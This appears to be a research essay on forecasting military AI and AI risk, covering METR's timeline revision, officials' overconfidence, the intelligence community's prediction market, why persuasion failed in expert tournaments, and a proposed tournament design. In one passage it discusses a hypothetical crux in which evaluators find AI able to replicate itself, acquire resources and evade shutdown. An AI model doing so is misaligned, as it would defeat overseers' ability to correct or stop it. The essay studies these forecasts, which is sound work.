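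How much weight their revision deserves depends on METR's estimate, which is less secure than a benchmark score. The 80% share is openly a guess, and with a 50% share the figure would be 1.45. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also ruled out growth in training computing power as the explanation, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for that. Most of their other methods, which include extending trends in how much of Anthropic's research is automated, also point to 2027, though one gives mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from the same company, so they are not independent checks. The direction of the revision seems well supported, but the exact year seems much less so.

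Forecasters who revise every week can change their estimates in smaller steps. Sentinel is a team that sifts millions of news items a week for early signs of catastrophe. In one weekly bulletin, Sentinel (2025) put the chance of an American airstrike on Venezuelan soil within weeks at 52%, down from 61%.

LEAP's panel gave far later dates for AGI than the AI Futures Project, but it did so in spring 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof and the METR report, and its definition of AGI requires far more than automated research. Its 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are therefore not directly comparable.

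### Defense analysts over the same period

Defense analysts do not seem to have published a comparable revision in 2026, although the early dates have reached the defense press. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on the news site Defense One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Most defense analysts' essays give no dated probabilities, so analysts who change their minds have no published number to revise.

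The nearest evidence is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal gathered 362 responses between April and June 2026 from people with knowledge of AI, security and government. Most were in North America, and the largest professional group, 28% of those who gave a field, was in international relations and security studies. Respondents split almost evenly on whether two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 (46%) or dozens would (54%), and only 10% put themselves near the middle. This matters for decisive advantage because a leader can hardly shut out its rivals if dozens of states and companies have the same capability.

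Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to keep control, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Respondents also thought that putting AI into military systems makes great power conflict more likely, through loss of control, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. The council ran the survey only once, so the results can't show whether respondents had recently changed their minds.

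The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, repeats its survey of strategists each year. In *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), 58% expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next ten years, seven points more than the year before. That question measures optimism about AI rather than expectations about its pace. Some questions also change from year to year. *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) again drew on the council's own network, so a shift in the totals may only mean that different people answered. LEAP avoids that problem by matching each person's answers across surveys.

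## How national security professionals forecast

The Council on Foreign Relations and Atlantic Council surveys record what strategists expect, but not how often strategists are right. Outsiders can seldom check, because officials rarely put numbers on their judgments and governments keep many of the important ones secret. The best public evidence comes from a quiz that nearly 2,000 officials took, a forecasting contest that US intelligence paid for, and a prediction market that ran for about ten years on a classified American network.

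### Overconfidence among officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar schools in Canada and Norway, which officers normally attend around the time they become colonels. Nearly three-quarters served in the military, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the sample includes many people who would not volunteer for a forecasting tournament. Many probably read defense analysis more often than they write it.

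Each participant saw 30 to 40 statements and estimated the probability that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned the present, so Friedman could score the answers immediately and show participants their biases. Only about 2,500 answers were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

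When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. On the Brier score, where lower is better, saying 90% when the right figure is 57% gives an expected score of 0.35 (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²), while saying 50% gives 0.25. The average participant scored 0.280, and 68% would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge to their scores. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

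Some of this overconfidence could come from the choice of statements, because a quiz full of surprising facts makes people look overconfident. But 775 online workers took the same survey as one War College class and were about as overconfident, so a career in national security does not seem to have helped much. When the Good Judgment Project's forecasters said 95%, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials, though the two groups answered different questions. The officials were even more overconfident in their few forecasts than in their answers about the present.

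Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% hunch as closer to 60%, and a 10% hunch as closer to 40%. That advice suits statements that are true about half the time, but it would be bad advice for rare events. If events that a forecaster calls 10% likely do happen one time in ten, raising the forecast to 40% doubles the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18. The study is therefore a reason to be wary when a defense analyst is 95% sure that the Army will miss a fielding date, but it is no reason to think that the same analyst should raise a 2% estimate of the chance that AI will overturn the nuclear balance.

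Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question mattered. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A tournament that asked only whether China will field large drone swarms before the United States does would probably get a higher figure for China than one that asked the question both ways. The excess is about five points per answer, which hardly matters to a forecast near 50% but would turn a 1% forecast into 6%, though nobody has measured the bias for events that rare.

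### A two-minute briefing

Some participants, chosen at random, first read a briefing about overconfidence, which took them two minutes on average. It showed how earlier classes had done and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The 689 people who read it scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

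Almost all of the gain from the briefing (91%) came from more cautious answers. The typical answer moved from 28 points away from 50% to 23 points away. The briefed group still did worse than people who answer 50% to everything, and the briefing closed only about two-fifths of that gap. Each person took one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. The Good Judgment Project also found that an hour of training improved forecasts, so some training before a tournament is probably worth the little time it takes.

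Organisers who brief participants on overconfidence after the first forecasts could mistake the briefing's effect for persuasion. Suppose an AI-risk researcher gives a capability a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and a defense analyst gives it 20%. If both then read about overconfidence and move to 75% and 30%, the gap shrinks from 70 points to 45, though neither has learned anything about AI.

Professionals can also be too cautious. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were systematically underconfident. David Mandel, a Canadian defense researcher who worked on that analysis, notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019) that the forecasts most important to policy were the most underconfident. He suggests that pressure from being held accountable is one reason. The same person may be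 too sure in a quick survey and too cautious in a report that a manager will review. A tournament falls between the two, so organisers can't correct defense analysts' forecasts by a fixed amount in advance.

### Superforecasters and analysts with secret information

Defense analysts in a tournament might face superforecasters, who have a reputation for beating professionals with access to secret intelligence. That reputation dates from the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* recounts that the agency chose five university and industry teams and that the Good Judgment Project won easily. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Philip Tetlock as saying that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Neither figure compares the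 project with intelligence analysts.

That comparison reached the public in November 2013 through David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in the project for the claim that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, adopted a similar figure. *Superforecasters*, its white paper (Karvetski, 2021), still put the margin at over 30%.

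In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin called it a common misconception that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. The study usually cited for this claim, by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. It compared the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts traded on the outcomes, with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate formula for combining forecasts. The formula took recent probabilities from a pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The last step helps when forecasters have separate pieces of evidence. If ten people each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

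The formula that combined the volunteers' forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. But the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways, which may explain much of the gap. The project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that well-combined polls were at least as accurate as market prices on geopolitical questions. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done if the same formula had combined their forecasts.

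Good Judgment has since conceded that its website had been imprecise. It has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and there was no superforecaster market that year to compare with the analysts' market. Its indirect argument is that the formula beat the analysts' market that year, and a superforecaster market did about as well as the formula the next year. This is suggestive, but it combines results from different years and different questions. The company does not know where the newspaper column's figure came from, but points out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared.

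Volunteers who traded in a market using public information roughly matched professionals who had classified information, a finding that has held up and is still surprising. The professionals may have trusted secret sources too much, or, as a commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review suggested, they may have been answering questions outside their specialties, such as a Horn of Africa specialist guessing the price of the rouble. In the second case, the result is weak evidence of how well analysts forecast in their own fields. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

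None of this is a good reason to discount defense analysts' views on military AI. IARPA's questions were mostly about political events that newspapers covered, and the agency ran a separate contest on science and technology, called ForeST, from 2013 to 2015. Secret test results may largely answer a question such as whether a rival's new sensors can find submarines. Leech and Yagudin also suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise matters more in complex fields like machine learning. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' AI forecasts were better than the superforecasters', which supports that suspicion.

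### The classified prediction market

The analysts' market shows what happened when a government built a forecasting system for its own staff. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces its history from its launch in 2010. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. For example, a contract might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.60 would then mean the market gave the test a 60% chance. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, but one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited them. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

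It is unclear whether the reports' authors missed much. Researchers compared the prediction market with finished reports on 99 questions. Because the reports used words like "likely", the researchers asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities they implied. The market's average Brier score was 0.188 (lower is better), compared with 0.252 for the reports as the analysts understood them.

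In Mandel's reanalysis of the data, the five readers' own forecasts, made alone before they opened the reports, scored 0.194, almost the same as the market. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, marginally better than the market. Their estimates of what a report implied also tended to follow their own opinions, so the score of 0.252 for those estimates may reflect the difficulty of turning prose into numbers more than the quality of the analysis. Mandel concludes only that this comparison can't settle whether the market was more accurate than the reports. The essays on military AI are also hard to compare, because "decisive" and "transformative" leave at least as much room for interpretation as "likely".

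### Why the agencies ignored it

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and sorted their explanations into five groups. An interviewee could give more than one explanation.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
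| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic problem was that no office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took on the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their research mission. Analysts also had no professional incentive to cite the market, and some had reason to avoid it. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would fear a record of their mistakes. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's.

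Some interviewees complained that the forecasts were not useful because the numbers did not bear on any decision the reader had to make. One said that big foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, and another said that the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". This objection was more common than a lack of transparency, which only two of the 25 raised as an obstacle. One interviewee did say that readers struggled with probabilities that came without the logic behind them.

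These are the perceptions of people who mostly already had some connection to forecasting projects. The researchers also drew them largely from a question about how to make future programs permanent, which invites answers about institutions. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) similarly concludes that some US government forecasting programs advanced the science without a clear user in mind. Horowitz worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

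The interviews suggest that a tournament on military AI may find it easier to recruit defense analysts than to get anyone in government to use the results. Thousands of intelligence staff joined the market although it offered no money, and one interviewee said many did so because they enjoyed it. A persuasion tournament would produce written reasons along with its numbers, which would satisfy the minority who wanted to see the logic but not the larger group who saw no use for the probabilities. Questions like the one in the nuclear study, which asked how to spend $500 million, come closer to what those readers needed.

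It is harder to judge whether fear of a permanent record would deter people from a tournament about AI. The interviewees were describing employees whose agencies could see their errors, and academics and think-tank analysts have less to fear from a score. But they depend on their reputations too, and the tournament would ask them for numerical forecasts in a field where most forecasters have made embarrassing errors since 2022. One interviewee advised sticking to short-term questions so that analysts could see results quickly. A tournament about the military balance in 2035 could give quick feedback only on its shorter-term questions.

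## Why persuasion failed

Argument alone has moved forecasters very little. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of discussion moved the skeptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Forecasters have changed their minds at other times, such as after the laboratory trial and after METR's report on Anthropic, and a good explanation has to account for that too.

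Many participants also made small changes that the 2023 medians don't show. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them. Few of the concerned participants attributed their changes to the other side's arguments. Of the six, three cited governments' new attention to AI, one had a better grasp of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

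### Too little contact

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 project partly to test the complaint that the groups in 2022 had had too little contact. The skeptics read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator present, and tried to summarise that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

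In a closing survey, participants wrote down the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants described the skeptics' case using points the skeptics had made themselves: killing everyone is extremely hard, extinction would take many unprecedented failures, and the case for extinction risk is mostly theoretical. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he saw no evidence the two sides would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

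Listing an opponent's best three arguments is a fairly low bar for showing that one understands them. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. The concerned participants also spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics did. The project is therefore a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds after hearing the case for concern than of whether concerned participants would change theirs after hearing the skeptics' case.

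Hearing the arguments does seem to change the minds of people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, taken before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and took questions. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

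| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' result can't be explained by their having more room to rise. The result for the experts is weak because only two of the ten moved. If experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as the next most familiar group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). Attendees rated their familiarity after the talk, so those it surprised may have been more likely to say they had known little. The audience had chosen to come and already put the risk at around 50%. Soares was the speaker and also an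 author of the study. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) found a similar pattern. Participants worked with an AI on personalised simulations that made a distant policy risk feel close. The closer the risk felt, the more their attitudes differed. This link was about one and a half times as strong for attitudes about satellites as for those about science funding, where people already seemed to have firmer opinions.

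Limited exposure to the arguments plausibly explains why people who have barely heard them remain unpersuaded. It only partly explains the 2022 tournament, where some superforecasters were nearly new to the arguments but four months of comment threads still did not change their minds. It hardly applies to 2023, because the skeptics had already taken part in the earlier tournament.

When Isch and colleagues asked 29 scientists who had worked with an opponent whether either side had shifted its views, about 34% described a change, 24% said there had been none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One reported that an analytical choice by their own team had caused part of the contradiction with the rival model. Another had learned when a collaborator's intuition was right and when their own was. These scientists usually had new data from studies that both sides had helped design, yet only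 about a third described a clear change. Two months of discussion without new data would probably change fewer minds.

### Different expectations for the next few years

People who understand each other may still disagree because they expect different things from the next few years. If that were the main reason, they would largely agree once they assumed the same events. The 2023 participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes and forecast the most promising. According to Karger, the best crux due by 2030 would close only about one point of the 25-point gap, on average.

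Rosenberg and colleagues use two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake, to show why persuasion failed. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.2%. If evaluators found by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change. Assuming a 22% chance that evaluators find these abilities, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's estimates, the gap would shrink by about one point on average, entirely because Yael's forecast would fall if they didn't.

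Group medians understate how much individuals could learn, because people's best cruxes differed. The researchers measured each crux's value as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The typical skeptic's own best crux was worth 9.5%, and the typical concerned participant's was worth 5.3%. For a skeptic whose initial forecast is 1%, a value of 9.5% is equivalent to a crux with a 20% chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. The rise to 3.4% would be substantial but would still leave the skeptic far from the concerned group.

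The camps were closer about the very long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and the dates are centuries apart, so few events before 2030 could show which is closer.

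### Base rates and chains of reasoning

The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of specific events rarely happen as predicted. The concerned participants thought AI was too unusual for most historical comparisons and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One of them, whom the researchers call Teshi, noticed that both camps multiply probabilities, but skeptics do it for the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants do it for the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

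A forecast can depend more on which outcome the forecaster thinks requires a series of steps than on the probability given to each step. Suppose a skeptic thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong and gives each an 80% chance. The chance of extinction is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. A concerned participant who thinks survival requires five things to go right, and also gives each an 80% chance, gets a 33% chance of survival and a 67% chance of extinction. With ten steps each, the two estimates of extinction would be 11% and 89%.

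The camps responded to different evidence, as would be expected if they trust different kinds of argument. A theoretical solution to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that most careful thinkers accepted would have cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% but left the skeptics' at 0.10%. The skeptics responded more to demonstrations of dangerous behavior, which explains why they took the evaluators' crux seriously.

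This explanation also fits two earlier results. In 2022, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about quite different threats. In the nuclear study, the two groups disagreed about the risk but not noticeably about deterrence.

The contrast between base rates and theory is not clear-cut, because the concerned group also had a base rate, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The skeptics preferred comparisons such as the Y2K computer scare and the slow progress of self-driving cars. Historical frequencies cannot show which past cases resemble AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may affect which kind of reasoning people prefer, but they do not know. I think the contrast between base rates and theory is still the best description of the disagreement, but it does not explain much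 about its causes.

Some of the gap may also come from different ideas of what a probability means. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star puts it at 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind. If skeptics tend to count only the risk that the evidence has established, and concerned participants also count the risk it has not ruled out, the two groups could agree on the evidence and still give very different probabilities.

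### Trusted peers

For each camp, the best crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The table gives group medians. The last column shows how informative the answer would be, as a share of the most informative answer possible.

| Crux by 2030 | Group | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe forecast if yes | Catastrophe forecast if no | Share of maximum |
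|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.67% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.39% | 2.43% |

Learning whether alignment researchers change their minds would probably widen the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics. The likelier answer is that they won't, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the typical skeptic's view unchanged. One skeptic explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would not be a reason to follow them.

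Participants may have given weight to changes of mind among people they trusted out of conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they treated such changes as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. The range of first forecasts within each camp supports this explanation. The concerned participants' forecasts ran from 4% to 65%, and the skeptics' from one in a billion to 3%, so neither group was enforcing a common view. The table also shows that even the best peer crux would leave almost all of a typical participant's uncertainty in place.

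A lack of trust better explains why argument failed. If participants doubted the other camp's judgment, they had little reason to change their minds simply because intelligent people disagreed with them. They would have needed evidence they could assess for themselves, and discussion supplied very little.

### How much a low forecast can be expected to rise

It can be rational to change a forecast only slightly. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so today's forecast should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities.

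Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%. Let p be the chance that new evidence will raise the forecast to 1%, and let r be the forecast, in percent, if it does not. Then 0.1 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × r. Since r cannot be negative, p cannot exceed 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the skeptic would become certain of safety in every other case. If the forecast would fall only to 0.05% without alarming evidence, p is about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95).

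A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. Eleven skeptics with estimates of 0.1% should therefore have expected at most about one of them to reach 1%. The same rule explains why their cruxes looked so weak, since any event that would alarm them had to be one they thought unlikely.

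The rule gives the concerned participants much more room to change their forecasts. Someone at 25% could, without contradiction, expect a 38% chance of falling to 1%, as long as the forecast would otherwise rise to about 40% (0.385 × 1 + 0.615 × 40 ≈ 25). The rule therefore helps explain why the skeptics stayed put but does little to explain why the concerned participants did.

The rule also limits only what forecasters can expect, and a consistent forecaster can be badly wrong. If AI is as dangerous as the concerned group believes, evidence should keep surprising the skeptics, and they should keep raising their forecasts. The rule doesn't explain why the two camps' initial forecasts differed by a factor of 250.

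### Confirmation without feedback

Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same prior beliefs, and who all know one another's current estimates, must have the same estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and notes that its assumption of identical priors is a weak point when applying it to real disagreements. The 2022 participants saw one another's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed.

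Karger and colleagues suspect that participants failed to reason rationally. They argue that participants may have had limited powers of reasoning and looked for confirmation of their views as the risk of an embarrassing score receded. This would make the stalemate less puzzling than if participants had been methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future. Forecasters who ignore awkward evidence will soon look foolish if the question is about next year, but not if it is about 2100.

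The strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. Both patterns fit the idea that people are less restrained in their opinions when their forecasts won't be scored.

Both also have more innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The overestimates may reflect only the common tendency to assume that others think as we do. The evidence concerns those who worry about AI risk, so it does less to explain why the superforecasters did not change their views.

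Forecasters did revise their forecasts when feedback arrived, as they did after the laboratory trial. But that feedback was also new evidence, and ideal reasoners would have revised too, so these cases fit the account without favoring it over simpler ones. An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by giving everyone the same evidence but scoring only some people's forecasts soon.

People who look for confirmation can still change their minds when someone answers their particular reasons with facts. Personalised conversations in which an AI presented relevant facts substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although many researchers had assumed that believers were almost immune to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. McCluskey similarly had his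 one success in 2022 with the participant who doubted that AI could understand cause and effect. But for most questions about 2100, neither side has facts that would settle the other's doubts.

### Whom the organisers recruited

The 2023 organisers chose participants because they disagreed about the risk from AI. Every skeptic had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and the organisers expected every concerned participant to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The 1% limit excluded from the skeptics anyone whom the 2022 discussions had persuaded to go above it. The remaining skeptics had already resisted four months of persuasion, so the project's results probably understate how far a typical skeptic would move.

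Recruitment cannot explain the 2022 result in the same way, because that tournament's organisers chose people for their forecasting records or expertise. The 2023 organisers did not look only for stubborn people. They also wanted participants who explained their reasoning well and worked well with others, which should have made persuasion easier.

### What carries over to defense analysts

Some of these obstacles would probably be weaker in a dispute about military AI. Many defense analysts have not studied the argument that automated research could speed up AI progress, and many AI-risk researchers know little about procurement or nuclear forces. Because part of the other side's case would be new to each group, the first hours of discussion might change their views more than they changed those of the 2023 skeptics. However, organisers shouldn't expect changes as large as those among newcomers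 in the Harvard audience, which was unusually receptive.

Events before 2030 would also matter more to a forecast of the military balance in 2035 than they did to the 2023 participants' forecasts for the period before 2100. The years up to 2030 made up seven of the 77 years those participants were considering, but they make up four of the nine years left for someone forecasting 2035 from the end of 2026.

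The arithmetic limit depends on the question. An analyst who gives AI a 9% chance of upending the balance between the United States and China could, without contradiction, expect up to a 30% chance (9 ÷ 30) of later raising that estimate to 30%. The analyst in the earlier example, who trusted nuclear deterrence and gave a decisive shift a 0.36% chance, could expect at most a 3.6% chance of raising that estimate to 10%. That analyst may keep the same forecast for the same reason the skeptics kept theirs.

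The disagreement over whether to rely on base rates or theory would carry over to military AI, but it would not divide the two camps neatly. On adoption, defense analysts rely on records such as the Army's long struggle with the Shadow drone, while AI-risk researchers reason from what a sufficiently capable AI could do. On nuclear deterrence, Fearon also relies on theory, because no state has ever attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival. It would be consistent for a defense analyst who saw faster fielding to revise a forecast about adoption but not one about deterrence.

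Distrust between the groups may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Defense analysts are likely to trust officers, or colleagues who have seen secret test results, more than they trust AI researchers with no experience of military organizations. AI-risk researchers may be just as reluctant to accept defense analysts' predictions about what the next generation of models will do. People with experience in both fields, such as Scharre and Steckler, might persuade either group more easily, but nobody has tested this.

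Secrecy would make the feedback problem worse. If governments classify the outcome of a two-year forecast, outside forecasters would be no more accountable for it than for a forecast about 2100.

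## What a tournament on military AI could ask and settle

Nobody seems to have run a persuasion tournament or an adversarial collaboration between defense analysts and AI-risk researchers, so the design below is a proposal. Karger and colleagues did raise the subject of military AI when they proposed tournaments on existential risk in 2022. They opened with an imaginary great-power war in the 2030s in which automated weapons help to kill at least 600 million people.

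The closest substitute for such a tournament is a survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked in government. The median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in every domain by 2032. Respondents were much less sure how AI would reshape conflict, with 32% unsure, 23% expecting new great-power conflict, 19% expecting more regional wars and 15% expecting no significant change. In written answers about what holds the military back, many blamed data systems that can't share information and a shortage of staff who understand AI, and about a quarter blamed slow procurement.

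The survey's respondents may not be typical defense analysts. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without proof of safety. But if many defense analysts now think as the respondents do, the two camps disagree mostly about adoption and its effects. Each respondent answered alone, so the survey can't show whether either camp could persuade the other.

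### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI-risk researcher and a defense analyst each forecast whether AI will upend the military balance between the United States and China by 2035. The researcher gives the necessary capability an 80% chance of arriving in time, armed forces a 70% chance of adopting it if it arrives, and a 70% chance of a decisive effect if they adopt it. The analyst's figures are 50%, 20% and 30%. The researcher's overall forecast is 39% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) and the analyst's is 3% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3). Once an earlier step happens, its probability drops out of the multiplication.

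| Situation | Researcher | Analyst | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 39% | 3% | 36 points | 13 |
| The capability arrives | 49% | 6% | 43 points | 8 |
| Armed forces then adopt it | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 2.3 |

If the capability arrived, the researcher would have been closer to the truth about the technology, but the two forecasts would be further apart in percentage points. The analyst's would rise by 3 points, from 3% to 6%, and the researcher's by 10. Arrival would settle only the smallest of their three disagreements. Accepting the researcher's figure for the capability alone would raise the analyst's original forecast from 3% to 4.8%. Accepting only the figure for the effect would raise it to 7%, and accepting only the figure for adoption would raise it to 10.5%.

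Fast AI progress alone may therefore fail to bring the camps into agreement. Slow progress would, because both forecasts fall to zero if the capability never arrives, but nobody could be sure of that until 2035.

### Fixing the measure of agreement in advance

The two people have moved closer by some measures and further apart by others. Between the first row of the table and the last, the gap grows from 36 points to 40, while the ratio falls from 13 to 2.3. The ratio depends on how the organisers word the question. If they ask instead for the chance that the balance will survive, it rises from 1.6 (97% against 61%) to 2.3 (70% against 30%). The odds ratio is the same for both wordings, and it falls from 21 to 5.

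The measures can also conflict over a smaller piece of evidence. Suppose both people agree that armed forces on course to adopt the capability by 2035 have a 70% chance of passing a fielding milestone by 2029, and that other armed forces have a 20% chance. If the military passes the milestone, the researcher's overall forecast rises to 50% and the analyst's to 7%. The gap widens to 43 points, but the ratio falls to 7. If the military misses it, the forecasts fall to 26% and 1.3%, so the gap narrows to 25 points and the ratio rises to 20. Organisers who chose between the gap and the ratio afterwards could report that the camps had converged either way.

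Before anyone forecasts, the organizers should state how they will measure disagreement. Percentage points are probably the better main measure for a shift in the military balance, because the expected benefit of preparing for one is proportional to its probability. The odds ratio is more informative for something very unlikely, such as a successful disarming strike on a nuclear power, because almost everyone would appear to agree if the gap were measured in percentage points.

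### Resolving the question about 2035

The effect on the balance of power is the hardest step to turn into a question. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and expect parties to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance. Two forecasters could watch the same events until 2035 and still disagree about whether the balance had shifted.

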